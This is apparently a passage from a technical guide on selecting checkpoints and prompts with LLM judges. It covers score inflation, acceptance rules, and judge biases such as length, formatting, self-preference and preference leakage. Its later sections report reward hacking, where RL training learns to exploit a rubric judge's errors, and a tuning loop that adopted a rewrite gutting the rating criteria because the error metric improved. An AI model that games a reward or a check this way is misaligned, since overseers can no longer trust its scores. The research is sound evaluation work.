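The main study had four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each rule and selection-set size. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction's selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

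Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC. Going from 16 to 256 questions raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. GSM8K showed no clear improvement, with no gain above 3.1 points for any rule or set size.

The formula predicted the average overstatement reasonably well for instructions adopted in the first round. The observed average was 9.1 points with 16 questions (9.0 predicted), 3.2 with 64 (3.8 predicted) and 0.1 with 256 (1.3 predicted). These predictions accounted for the rule that an instruction is adopted only if it scores higher than the current one. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points, so a developer shouldn't subtract the formula's value from a single score and treat the result as exact.

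Hu and Tang found the same inflation in GEPA, a program that improves instructions and returns the one with the highest validation score. With 16 validation questions on Banking77, the returned instruction's validation score was 24.6 points above its held-out accuracy. The best alternative they checked was only 1.8 points more accurate, but they checked only about a quarter of the candidates, so the true regret may have been larger.

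Reported progress is even less informative when the starting point is already good. When GEPA started from an instruction it had already improved, the reported gains with 16 questions were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. Late checkpoints of a successful run are similar because there is little left to gain and many chances for a score to be high by luck.

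### Stricter rules, margins and patience

An obvious response to random error is to demand stronger evidence before replacing the current choice. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with several stricter rules:

- **McNemar's test** counts only the questions on which the two versions differ, and accepts the new one if its lead is statistically significant.
- **PACE** goes through those questions one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. In the version they tested, a new instruction needed at least eight more wins than losses.
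- **Select-then-confirm** picks a winner on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.
- **The Bayes gate** uses a pilot run to estimate how often new versions help and by how much. It shrinks the measured gains accordingly, and accepts a version only if both its measured gain and its shrunken gain are positive.

Stricter rules helped when each decision had its own fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayes gate did 0.77 points better per decision, mainly because it accepted a new version in 8% of cases instead of 44%.

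The advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused the same questions. The table shows the average held-out gains, in points, with 16 selection questions. Hu and Tang did not include PACE in this part of the study.

| Rule | TREC, smaller model | TREC, larger model | Banking77 | GSM8K | Changes accepted in 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 69 |
| McNemar's test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 |
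| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 31 |
| Bayes gate | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 50 |

Using McNemar's test avoided the small loss on Banking77 but missed most of the gain available on TREC. Across all four settings, the Bayes gate averaged 2.1 points below greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm averaged 1.6 points below it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

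A minimum margin has the same drawback when choosing checkpoints, because it can reject a checkpoint that is really better. Suppose a new checkpoint is 3 points better than the current choice and the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, as in the earlier example with 100 prompts. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires a measured lead of about 7.4 points, which the new checkpoint would reach about one time in six. With 1,000 prompts, the required lead falls to 2.3 points, and the new checkpoint would pass about two times in three.

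A margin makes most sense if switching checkpoints has a drawback. If the developer has already trained and stored both checkpoints, choosing the one with the higher score is better on average, unless there's a prior reason to favour the other. Late in a run, the last checkpoint's strong results in earlier comparisons may be a reason to favour it.

The same method gives the effect of patience. Suppose quality rises by 1 point per checkpoint and the standard error of each difference is again 4.5 points. With a patience of one, the run has a 41% chance of ending at the second checkpoint because it scores below the first. With a patience of three, the run ends at the fourth checkpoint only if the second, third and fourth all score below the first, which has a probability of about 11%. The longer patience can also require training and judging up to three more checkpoints after the real peak,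 and each one is another chance for a checkpoint to win through random error.

### Reusing the same prompts

If the developer keeps using the same prompts, a lucky score carries over into later comparisons. The error in each comparison is the new candidate's error minus the current choice's error, so a better candidate may fail to beat a current choice that won partly by luck. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It works like a hidden margin, and they suggest it may explain why adding a stricter rule didn't help.

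The inflation in their greedy runs also grew with reuse. With 16 questions, the current instruction's excess score averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20, relative to any excess the starting instruction already had. With 256 questions, it rose from 0.0 to 1.7.

Drawing new questions in every round removes the random error carried over from earlier rounds but introduces new random error each time. Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 questions and three runs. The process adopted 33 new instructions instead of 16, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs in one setting aren't conclusive, but they give no reason to change the prompts between comparisons. For checkpoints, changing the prompts would also lose the benefit of pairing.

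Reusing the same prompts across runs is easier to overlook. A developer who trains ten models with different settings and saves ten checkpoints of each has 100 candidates, even if they report only the best one from each run. With independent errors of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good candidates would score 12.5 points too high on average. Training models on several versions of the data and testing them on the same prompts adds more candidates.

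### Scoring the winner on fresh prompts

The simplest correction is to score the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts, as a developer with labels would do with a test set. The developer should also score the last checkpoint on these prompts to see whether the chosen one is better by enough to justify the selection process.

Hu and Tang tested this after 19 rounds by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused questions. In runs with 16 selection questions, the gain measured on those 16 was 10.8 points too high on average, and its typical error (root mean square) was 15.5 points. Using the 64 unused questions removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Scoring both instructions on them took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the search had used.

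An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2. A small fresh set gives an unbiased estimate, but it can be less accurate than the original score. In runs that had used 256 selection questions, the original score was off by 4.7 points, while the estimate from 64 fresh questions was off by 6.7. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

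If no more prompts are available, the developer can set some aside before choosing. Splitting 500 prompts in half leaves 250 for the choice, which raises the standard error by about 40%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose a method called SIREN that uses the data more fully. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and splits the questions at random ten times. In each split, one half determines how much weight each candidate gets and the other half measures the weighted result. SIREN then averages over the splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection step.

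SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions with 11 models, two methods of searching for better prompts and four search budgets. The winner's scores on the questions used to pick it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of that value.

Those figures exaggerate the advantage, because the reference value is for SIREN's own weighted rule, which barely favours the best candidate. With ten candidates, nine scoring 30% and one scoring 40%, the best one gets a weight of 10.9% instead of an equal share of 10%. The winner's score can therefore exceed the reference just because the winner is better than the average candidate. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared each method with fresh data for its own rule, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. With more than 1,000 questions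 and at most ten candidates, there was little inflation to correct. A developer releasing one checkpoint needs that checkpoint's score on fresh prompts, which SIREN doesn't estimate.

A set of fresh prompts works as an independent check only once. If the chosen checkpoint does badly on them and the developer switches to the runner-up, the prompts have become part of the selection, and the runner-up's score on them may be inflated too.

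### More prompts don't remove bias

Suppose checkpoint A is 2 points better than checkpoint B, but the judge's bias favors B by 3 points. On average, the judge then scores B 1 point higher. If its verdicts on the two checkpoints differ on 20% of prompts, it picks B 59% of the time with 100 prompts, 76% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. Scoring B on fresh prompts with the same judge would confirm the wrong choice, because the same bias would affect the new scores.

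## Judge biases that move the choice

Whether a judge's bias changes which checkpoint wins depends on how it develops during the run. We can write the judge's score for checkpoint t as

J(t) = Q(t) + b(t) + noise,

where Q(t) is true quality and b(t) is the bias. A constant bias cancels when a developer compares two checkpoints, but one that grows from 2 to 8 points during the run gives the last checkpoint a 6-point advantage over the first. This is differential bias, judge error that differs systematically between checkpoints.

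### How far a growing bias shifts the choice

Suppose quality peaks at epoch t\* and falls away on both sides:

Q(t) = Q(t\*) − a(t − t\*)².

A larger a means a sharper peak. Suppose also that the bias grows by β points per epoch. After the peak, the judge's score keeps rising until quality falls as fast as the bias grows. Quality falls at a rate of 2a(t − t\*), so the score is highest at

t = t\* + β/(2a).

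The choice is β/(2a) epochs late, and the regret is a times the square of that delay, or β²/(4a).

In this invented run, a is 0.5, quality peaks at 60 in epoch 4, and the bias starts at zero in epoch 1 and grows by 3 points per epoch.

| Epoch | True quality | Bias | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 0 | 55.5 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 3 | 61.0 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 6 | 65.5 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 9 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 59.5 | 12 | 71.5 |
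| 6 | 58.0 | 15 | 73.0 |
| 7 | 55.5 | 18 | 73.5 |
| 8 | 52.0 | 21 | 73.0 |

The judge picks epoch 7, three epochs late, and the developer loses 4.5 points of quality. Early stopping with a patience of one would end the run after epoch 8 and keep the same checkpoint. The developer can't see the problem in the judge's scores, because they rise and level off just as they would in a healthy run.

The regret grows with the square of β, so even a partial correction helps a lot. Cutting β, the growth of the bias, from 3 points per epoch to 1 would move the choice to epoch 5 and reduce the regret from 4.5 points to 0.5.

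A flatter peak makes the loss larger. With a = 0.25, the judge would pick epoch 10, if the run lasted that long, and lose 9 points. Random error does little harm when checkpoints are nearly equal, but a steadily growing bias can move the choice so far along a flat stretch that the chosen checkpoint is no longer nearly as good as the best one.

If a bias grows fast enough during the run, the judge always picks the last checkpoint. A growing bias does no harm if quality is still rising when the run ends, because the last checkpoint is then the best one. A bias that shrinks during the run makes the judge pick a checkpoint that is too early.

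A judge's bias for or against a feature of the answers can change the choice of checkpoint only if that feature varies between checkpoints. The developer can check whether some of these features vary without labels, for instance by counting the words and headings in each checkpoint's answers.

In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) describes Google guidance that judges may favour longer answers, change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score models related to them more highly.

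### Position

Position bias rarely affects the choice between checkpoints, because the developer sets the order of the answers and training doesn't change it. If every checkpoint's answer comes first against the same opponent, every checkpoint gets roughly the same advantage. The main exception is a chain of comparisons in which the newer checkpoint always comes first.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured position bias and several other biases. The study tested nine bias-reduction methods on five judges, using pairs of answers that a fair judge should call a tie. Its bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the answer with a given feature, minus the share on which it prefers the other answer. If ties count as half a win, a score of +0.40 gives answers with the feature a win rate of 70% instead of 50%.

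When both answers were identical, no judge had a position bias above 0.04. Order still affected comparisons of different answers. Requiring the same verdict in both orders raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21% on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, although some of the added ties may have come from random inconsistency.

Swapping also lowered measured accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer looks attractive. This drop isn't a reason to avoid swapping when choosing a checkpoint, because Soumik counted a tie as an error whenever one answer was better, whereas a win rate counts it as half a win. If the judge always names a winner, the win rate after swapping is the average of the win rates from the two orders.

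### Length

Length bias is more dangerous because training often changes the length of a model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning moves it towards the length of the training examples, and preference training can keep increasing it. Training can also make answers shorter, for instance by teaching a model to obey length limits. In that case, a judge that favours long answers would tend to pick a checkpoint from too early in training.

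Soumik tested length bias with 50 pairs of answers in which one was meant to be longer without adding facts. The longer answers averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. The table shows the results for a plain prompt and for a combined method, which asks the judge to score five criteria, reason step by step and compare the answers in both orders. The last two columns give the percentage agreement with people on MT-Bench, including ties.

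| Judge | Length bias, plain | Length bias, combined | Agreement, plain | Agreement, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0 | 69.5 |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured the padded answers, Claude slightly favoured the short ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the complete version in 88 to 100% of cases.

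The combined method brought Claude and Gemini Flash clearly closer to human verdicts, but it also increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. With only 50 pairs, changes of about 0.1 could be random error, but the shifts for Claude and GPT-4o were much larger. A developer who chose this method for its better agreement could therefore get a judge that biases the choice of checkpoint further toward longer answers. These experiments used models available in spring 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

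Llama's score of +0.44 means a padded answer wins 72% of the time, 22 points above an even split. Suppose a model's answers grew from 64 to 178 words over ten epochs, the extra length didn't improve them, and this advantage built up evenly. The bias would then add 2.2 points per epoch. With the quality curve from the earlier example, the judge would pick epoch 6, which is 2 points worse than the best checkpoint. Claude's bias of −0.12 would move the choice to epoch 3, which is half a point worse than the best.

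Length-controlled win rates remove much of this effect but leave other biases in place. The correction estimates how the chance of winning varies with length, so it doesn't remove an advantage that a checkpoint has on both short and long answers. If a late checkpoint puts headings on every answer and the judge favors headings, the regression attributes the extra wins to the model's general strength.

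### Formatting and tone

Formatting produced the largest biases in Soumik's study. Each test pair presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 corresponds to an 88% win rate for markdown over plain prose. If a fixed opponent writes plain prose and the share of a model's answers in markdown rises from 20% to 60% during training, the model's win rate with this judge would rise by about 15 points with no change in content.

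Some of the judges' preference for markdown may be legitimate, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to use. Two people who read 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough because it comes from two readers, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

The bias also depends on the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version in every mathematics comparison. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose, with a score of −0.45. Developers who test checkpoints mainly on technical questions should therefore expect more formatting bias than those who test on stories.

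Formatting probably changes most early in supervised fine-tuning, because a model can learn to use headings and lists from relatively few examples. A judge's bias toward formatting can therefore make the first few checkpoints look worse than they are. Once nearly every answer has headings and lists, the bias is about the same for all later checkpoints and no longer affects the choice between them. Preference training and reinforcement learning can keep changing the format for longer, especially if the reward comes from a judge with the same bias.

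Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the markdown preference from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined method was less reliable, and Claude's preference under it was +0.73. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them. This stops changes in markdown from affecting the scores but also hides real improvements, such as a table that makes figures easier to compare.

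In a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, changing one of five presentation features reversed a judge's verdict 28.6% of the time on average, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). For GPT-4o, the rate was 39.4% when the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists and 36.6% when they changed the length. These percentages overstate the effect on an average score because judges sometimes reverse their verdicts on an unchanged pair, and reversals in opposite directions cancel out.

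There is much less evidence on confident tone. Soumik compared only markdown with plain prose and lists formal and casual wording among the untested features. If the training answers rarely express doubt, the model may learn to leave out phrases such as "I'm not sure", and a judge that can't check the facts may mistake the more confident answers for more accurate ones. The rising confidence that distorts validation loss isn't evidence of this change in tone, because a model can assign high probability to words that express doubt.

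### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of its model family, higher than their quality warrants. It can arise when a developer uses the same model as the starting point for training and as the judge.

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answers 30% of the time, the model would choose them 51% of the time.

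A strong model's answers may really be better, so a judge that often chooses its own answers isn't necessarily biased. Comparing its choices with people's allows for this, as far as people can recognise quality, but doesn't explain why the judge still favours its own answers more than people do. A judge that scores long, structured answers higher and also writes them would favour its own work even if it applied the same standard to every model.

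*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) points out another problem, that people and LLM judges may use a rating scale differently. If a judge rates everything a point higher than people do, it will also rate its own answers a point too high, but that isn't self-preference.

Questions with known answers make it easier to separate quality from bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. The more accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and those preferences were usually justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

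However, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions when that answer was wrong and the other was right. A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is correct on each of 100 problems, and the judge's own is correct on 94. The judge picks its own answer on 92 of those 94 and on 5 of the other 6. Then 95% of its 97 votes for itself are correct, even though it picks its own answer 83% of the time when that answer is wrong.

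Even those mistakes may have little to do with who wrote the answer. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as

excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer),

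with both answers facing the same better one. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning on average, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. The excess was therefore 19 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two probabilities were almost equal, at about 35%.

Across 16 models and nine datasets, the comparison with other models' wrong answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Some of the largest remaining effects came from stronger judges, but often on small samples, because strong models make fewer mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, got only 50 factual questions wrong. For the open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was better, so those results depend on their judgement too.

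Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked instead at pairs of equally good answers. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. The self-preference score is then

share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − comparison rate,

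where the judge has to make the same choice in both orders. The comparison rate is how often it picks a designated answer when two other models wrote the pair.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a comparison rate of 43%, for a score of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19% of pairs, against 42%, for a score of −0.23. Overall, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. Even among the 13 models that could reliably recognise a clearly better answer, six favoured themselves and four favoured others by more than 0.08.

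Subtracting the comparison rate probably doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. In the comparison pairs, each of the other models' answers takes a turn as the designated one, so a judge that always prefers headings will pick the designated answer in at most about half of the pairs. If its own answers have headings and the others' don't, it will pick its own every time, and the method would record this as strong self-preference. The result also depends on the two models that decided which answers were equal. A judge that disagrees with them about its own answers will seem biased for or against itself.

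The findings of Arena and of Yang and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Roytburg and colleagues. Judges can choose their own answers more often than human raters choose them, even if most of the excess comes from ordinary errors or shared taste. Some self-preference seems to remain, but it varies so much between judges that a developer can't assume its size or even its direction.

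A judge may partly recognise its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own text, and found that the better a model did this, the more it favoured that text. A discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum explains this preference without recognition. A judge in effect evaluates an answer by answering the question again, and two copies of one model are likely to give the same answer, even when it is wrong.

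Self-preference is hard to remove by disguising who wrote an answer. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced it by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. Chen and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step also reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects and sometimes an increase.

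A judge's preference for its own outputs affects the choice of checkpoint only if some checkpoints resemble the judge more than others. For example, if the judge is the model that training started from, the earliest checkpoints will be most like it, and self-preference would favour stopping too early. The effect may be small. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

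Self-preference can't explain every failure by a judge that wrote the texts it is judging. In the rice-farming study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every version of the advice and was poor at finding the best one, but favoring all its own texts equally wouldn't have changed their order.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on the judge's own writing. Many developers train a smaller language model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one, the teacher. If the judge is related to the teacher, it can inflate the student's scores, which is called preference leakage.

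*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. They may be the same model. One may have inherited from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues' main experiment tested the closest relation, in which teacher and judge are the same model. Three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers to produce the students. The three teachers then judged comparisons between the students on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

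For each student, they compared the win rate from its own teacher with the win rate from the other student's teacher:

inflation = (own teacher's win rate − average of the two) / average of the two.

The preference leakage score averages this inflation over the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so the inflation is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. Gemini's student has the same inflation, because Gemini gives it 60% and GPT-4o gives it 40%, so the score is also 20%. The experiment's scores are below, in per cent.

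| Teachers compared | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The highest preference leakage score, 37.1%, would correspond to win rates of about 69% from one judge and 31% from the other if the two averaged 50%. AlpacaEval 2.0 reduces the effect of length, but the scores for comparisons involving Gemini were still between 18 and 20%, so length control can't be relied on to remove preference leakage.

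GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased despite their near-zero scores, because the measure captures only how much two judges disagree in favour of their own students and would miss a preference they share. It also can't show which judge is wrong when they disagree, because the main experiment had no human ratings for comparison.

Preference leakage also increased with the share of training data written by the teacher. Li and colleagues tested this by mixing between 10 and 70% of the original synthetic answers with human-written answers or answers from other models, keeping the total at 30,000. Leakage was strongest in the smallest students of each family they tested, perhaps because small models mainly learn features that recur in the training data, such as format.

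### Does leakage favour later checkpoints?

Preference leakage could move the choice within a single run. The argument has three steps:

1. Training on a teacher's answers makes later checkpoints write more like the teacher.
2. A judge related to the teacher favours that style beyond its quality.
3. The judge's bias therefore grows during training, and it tends to pick too late a checkpoint.

Li and colleagues tested the judge's preference for the teacher's style, but without a human standard, and the size of the preference depended strongly on the pair of judges. They compared finished students with different teachers, so they didn't test how a student's style develops from one checkpoint to the next. In the closest experiment, they varied the amount of teacher-written data and found that more of it produced more leakage. But they trained a separate student on each mixture, and training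 on more of a teacher's answers isn't the same as training on the same answers for more epochs.

We can reasonably expect a student to become more like its teacher at first, because supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the teacher's words. We can be much less certain that this continues late in a run, since the student may pick up the teacher's format and phrasing in the first epoch and then change in other ways. The claim that a related judge favours later checkpoints is therefore an inference from Li and colleagues' results, not one of their findings.

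The effect of leakage on the choice depends on when the bias appears during training, as well as on its total size. Suppose leakage adds 10 points to a student's score by the end of training, and quality follows the curve from the earlier example, peaking at epoch 4. If all 10 points are added by epoch 2, the judge still picks epoch 4. If the bias grows by 1 point per epoch, the judge picks epoch 5, where quality is half a point below the peak. If all 10 points are added between epochs 6 and 7, the judge picks epoch 7, where quality is 4.5 points below the peak.

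In the run published by Kaur and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was both teacher and judge. AlpacaEval scores rose strongly at first and levelled off from epoch 7, which suggests when leakage stopped growing. If it had kept growing after that, true quality would have had to fall at about the same rate to keep the scores level. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that leakage had stopped growing by then. The early rise is harder to interpret, because better answers and a closer resemblance to GPT-4-Turbo would both have raised the score.

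A direct test would have a related judge, an unrelated judge and people all rate the checkpoints of one run. If the related judge's scores rose further above the human ratings over the run while the unrelated judge's gap stayed constant, leakage would be the likely cause. If both gaps grew together, the cause would more likely be a shared bias, such as one toward longer answers.

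## Overfitting to the judge

Overfitting to the judge means that the judge's score improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not. This can happen in three settings. Developers may use the judge only to pick one of a run's finished checkpoints. They may tune many runs against the same judge, changing the data or settings after each run and keeping whatever scores higher. They may also use the judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

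### How much pressure each practice applies

We can compare these practices by how many bits of information pass from the judge to the final model, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Four such answers are enough to identify one of 16 checkpoints, so choosing among 16 takes at most 4 bits from the judge, even if the scores summarise thousands of verdicts. Choosing among 1,000 checkpoints takes at most 10 bits.

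Tuning takes more information from the judge than selection does, because each result influences the next run. A developer who learns only whether each of 100 runs beat the best one so far receives up to 100 bits and can use them to design new candidates. Training takes far more. *PragReST* used one judge for both reinforcement learning and selection. It trained on up to 3,000 questions in four passes, sampling eight answers per question on each pass, so the judge could return up to 96,000 verdicts. Choosing among the fewer than 100 checkpoints took less than 7 bits.

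A bit count limits the judge's influence but doesn't measure the harm. A single bit is enough to choose the worse of two checkpoints, and a length bias that grows during a run can move the choice by several epochs. Selection can't create behaviour that none of the checkpoints has. Suppose 2% of a checkpoint's answers have no real content, and the judge passes 60% of them. During selection, these answers add only 1.2 percentage points to the checkpoint's score. Training against the judge can reward them until they make up nearly all of the output, and the judge would then pass nearly 60% of the answers although hardly any were useful.

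An automated tuning loop can also produce errors that nobody anticipated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which one language model rewrote another's instructions for rating software from 1 to 5. A program kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder, so the second model stopped producing ratings and the program filled in a 3 for every missing rating. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the program adopted the rewrite.

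The fault there was in the program around the model, but the process was the same. Wahi argues that such a search moves towards evaluation errors rather than averaging them out. The evidence is one engineer's account of test suites with 9 to 100 cases each, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against using one judge for both training and selection has three premises: the judge's scores contain errors that a model can exploit, enough optimisation leads the model to exploit them, and selecting with the same judge treats the resulting score gains as progress.

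Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence on all three. Reward hacking means raising the reward in training without improving what the reward stands for. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the answers against the same criteria.

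The judges made these errors before training began. If the panel's majority vote is taken as correct, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria on the untrained model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%.

To see whether training led the model towards these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint:

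exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. By the end of the medical run, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that all three panel members marked as unmet.

The training judge's score did not show this. In all four runs, it peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, so a developer selecting by that score would have kept a checkpoint from the end of the run. That was too late with GPT-4o-mini, as the medical run's score on HealthBench (a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians) peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

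The premise about optimisation is the least certain of the three, because whether a model learns to exploit a judge's errors depends on the model, the prompts and the length of training.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Researchers studied this question with reward models before LLM judges were commonly used as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

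The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the fall with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score relative to the start was approximately

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d),

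where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas also give the share of the peak gain that remains at other distances.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
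| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

In their reinforcement learning runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaks at step 200, a developer who stops at step 100 keeps about 85% of the gain, and one who stops at step 400 keeps about 61%. Stopping at half the ideal length therefore loses less of the gain than stopping at double, although missing the peak by 100 steps loses about the same amount in either direction.

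A developer without labels can't use these curves to decide when to stop, because estimating α and β requires gold scores. But the curves show that a rising proxy score is no reason to continue. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. A developer therefore can't work out the stopping point from the size of the judge's training set.

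Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, choosing higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rose, as with the winner's curse. For the gold score to fall, either the noise must be of a different kind or the errors must grow as the model's answers change.

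A common precaution is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't raise it at a given distance from the starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

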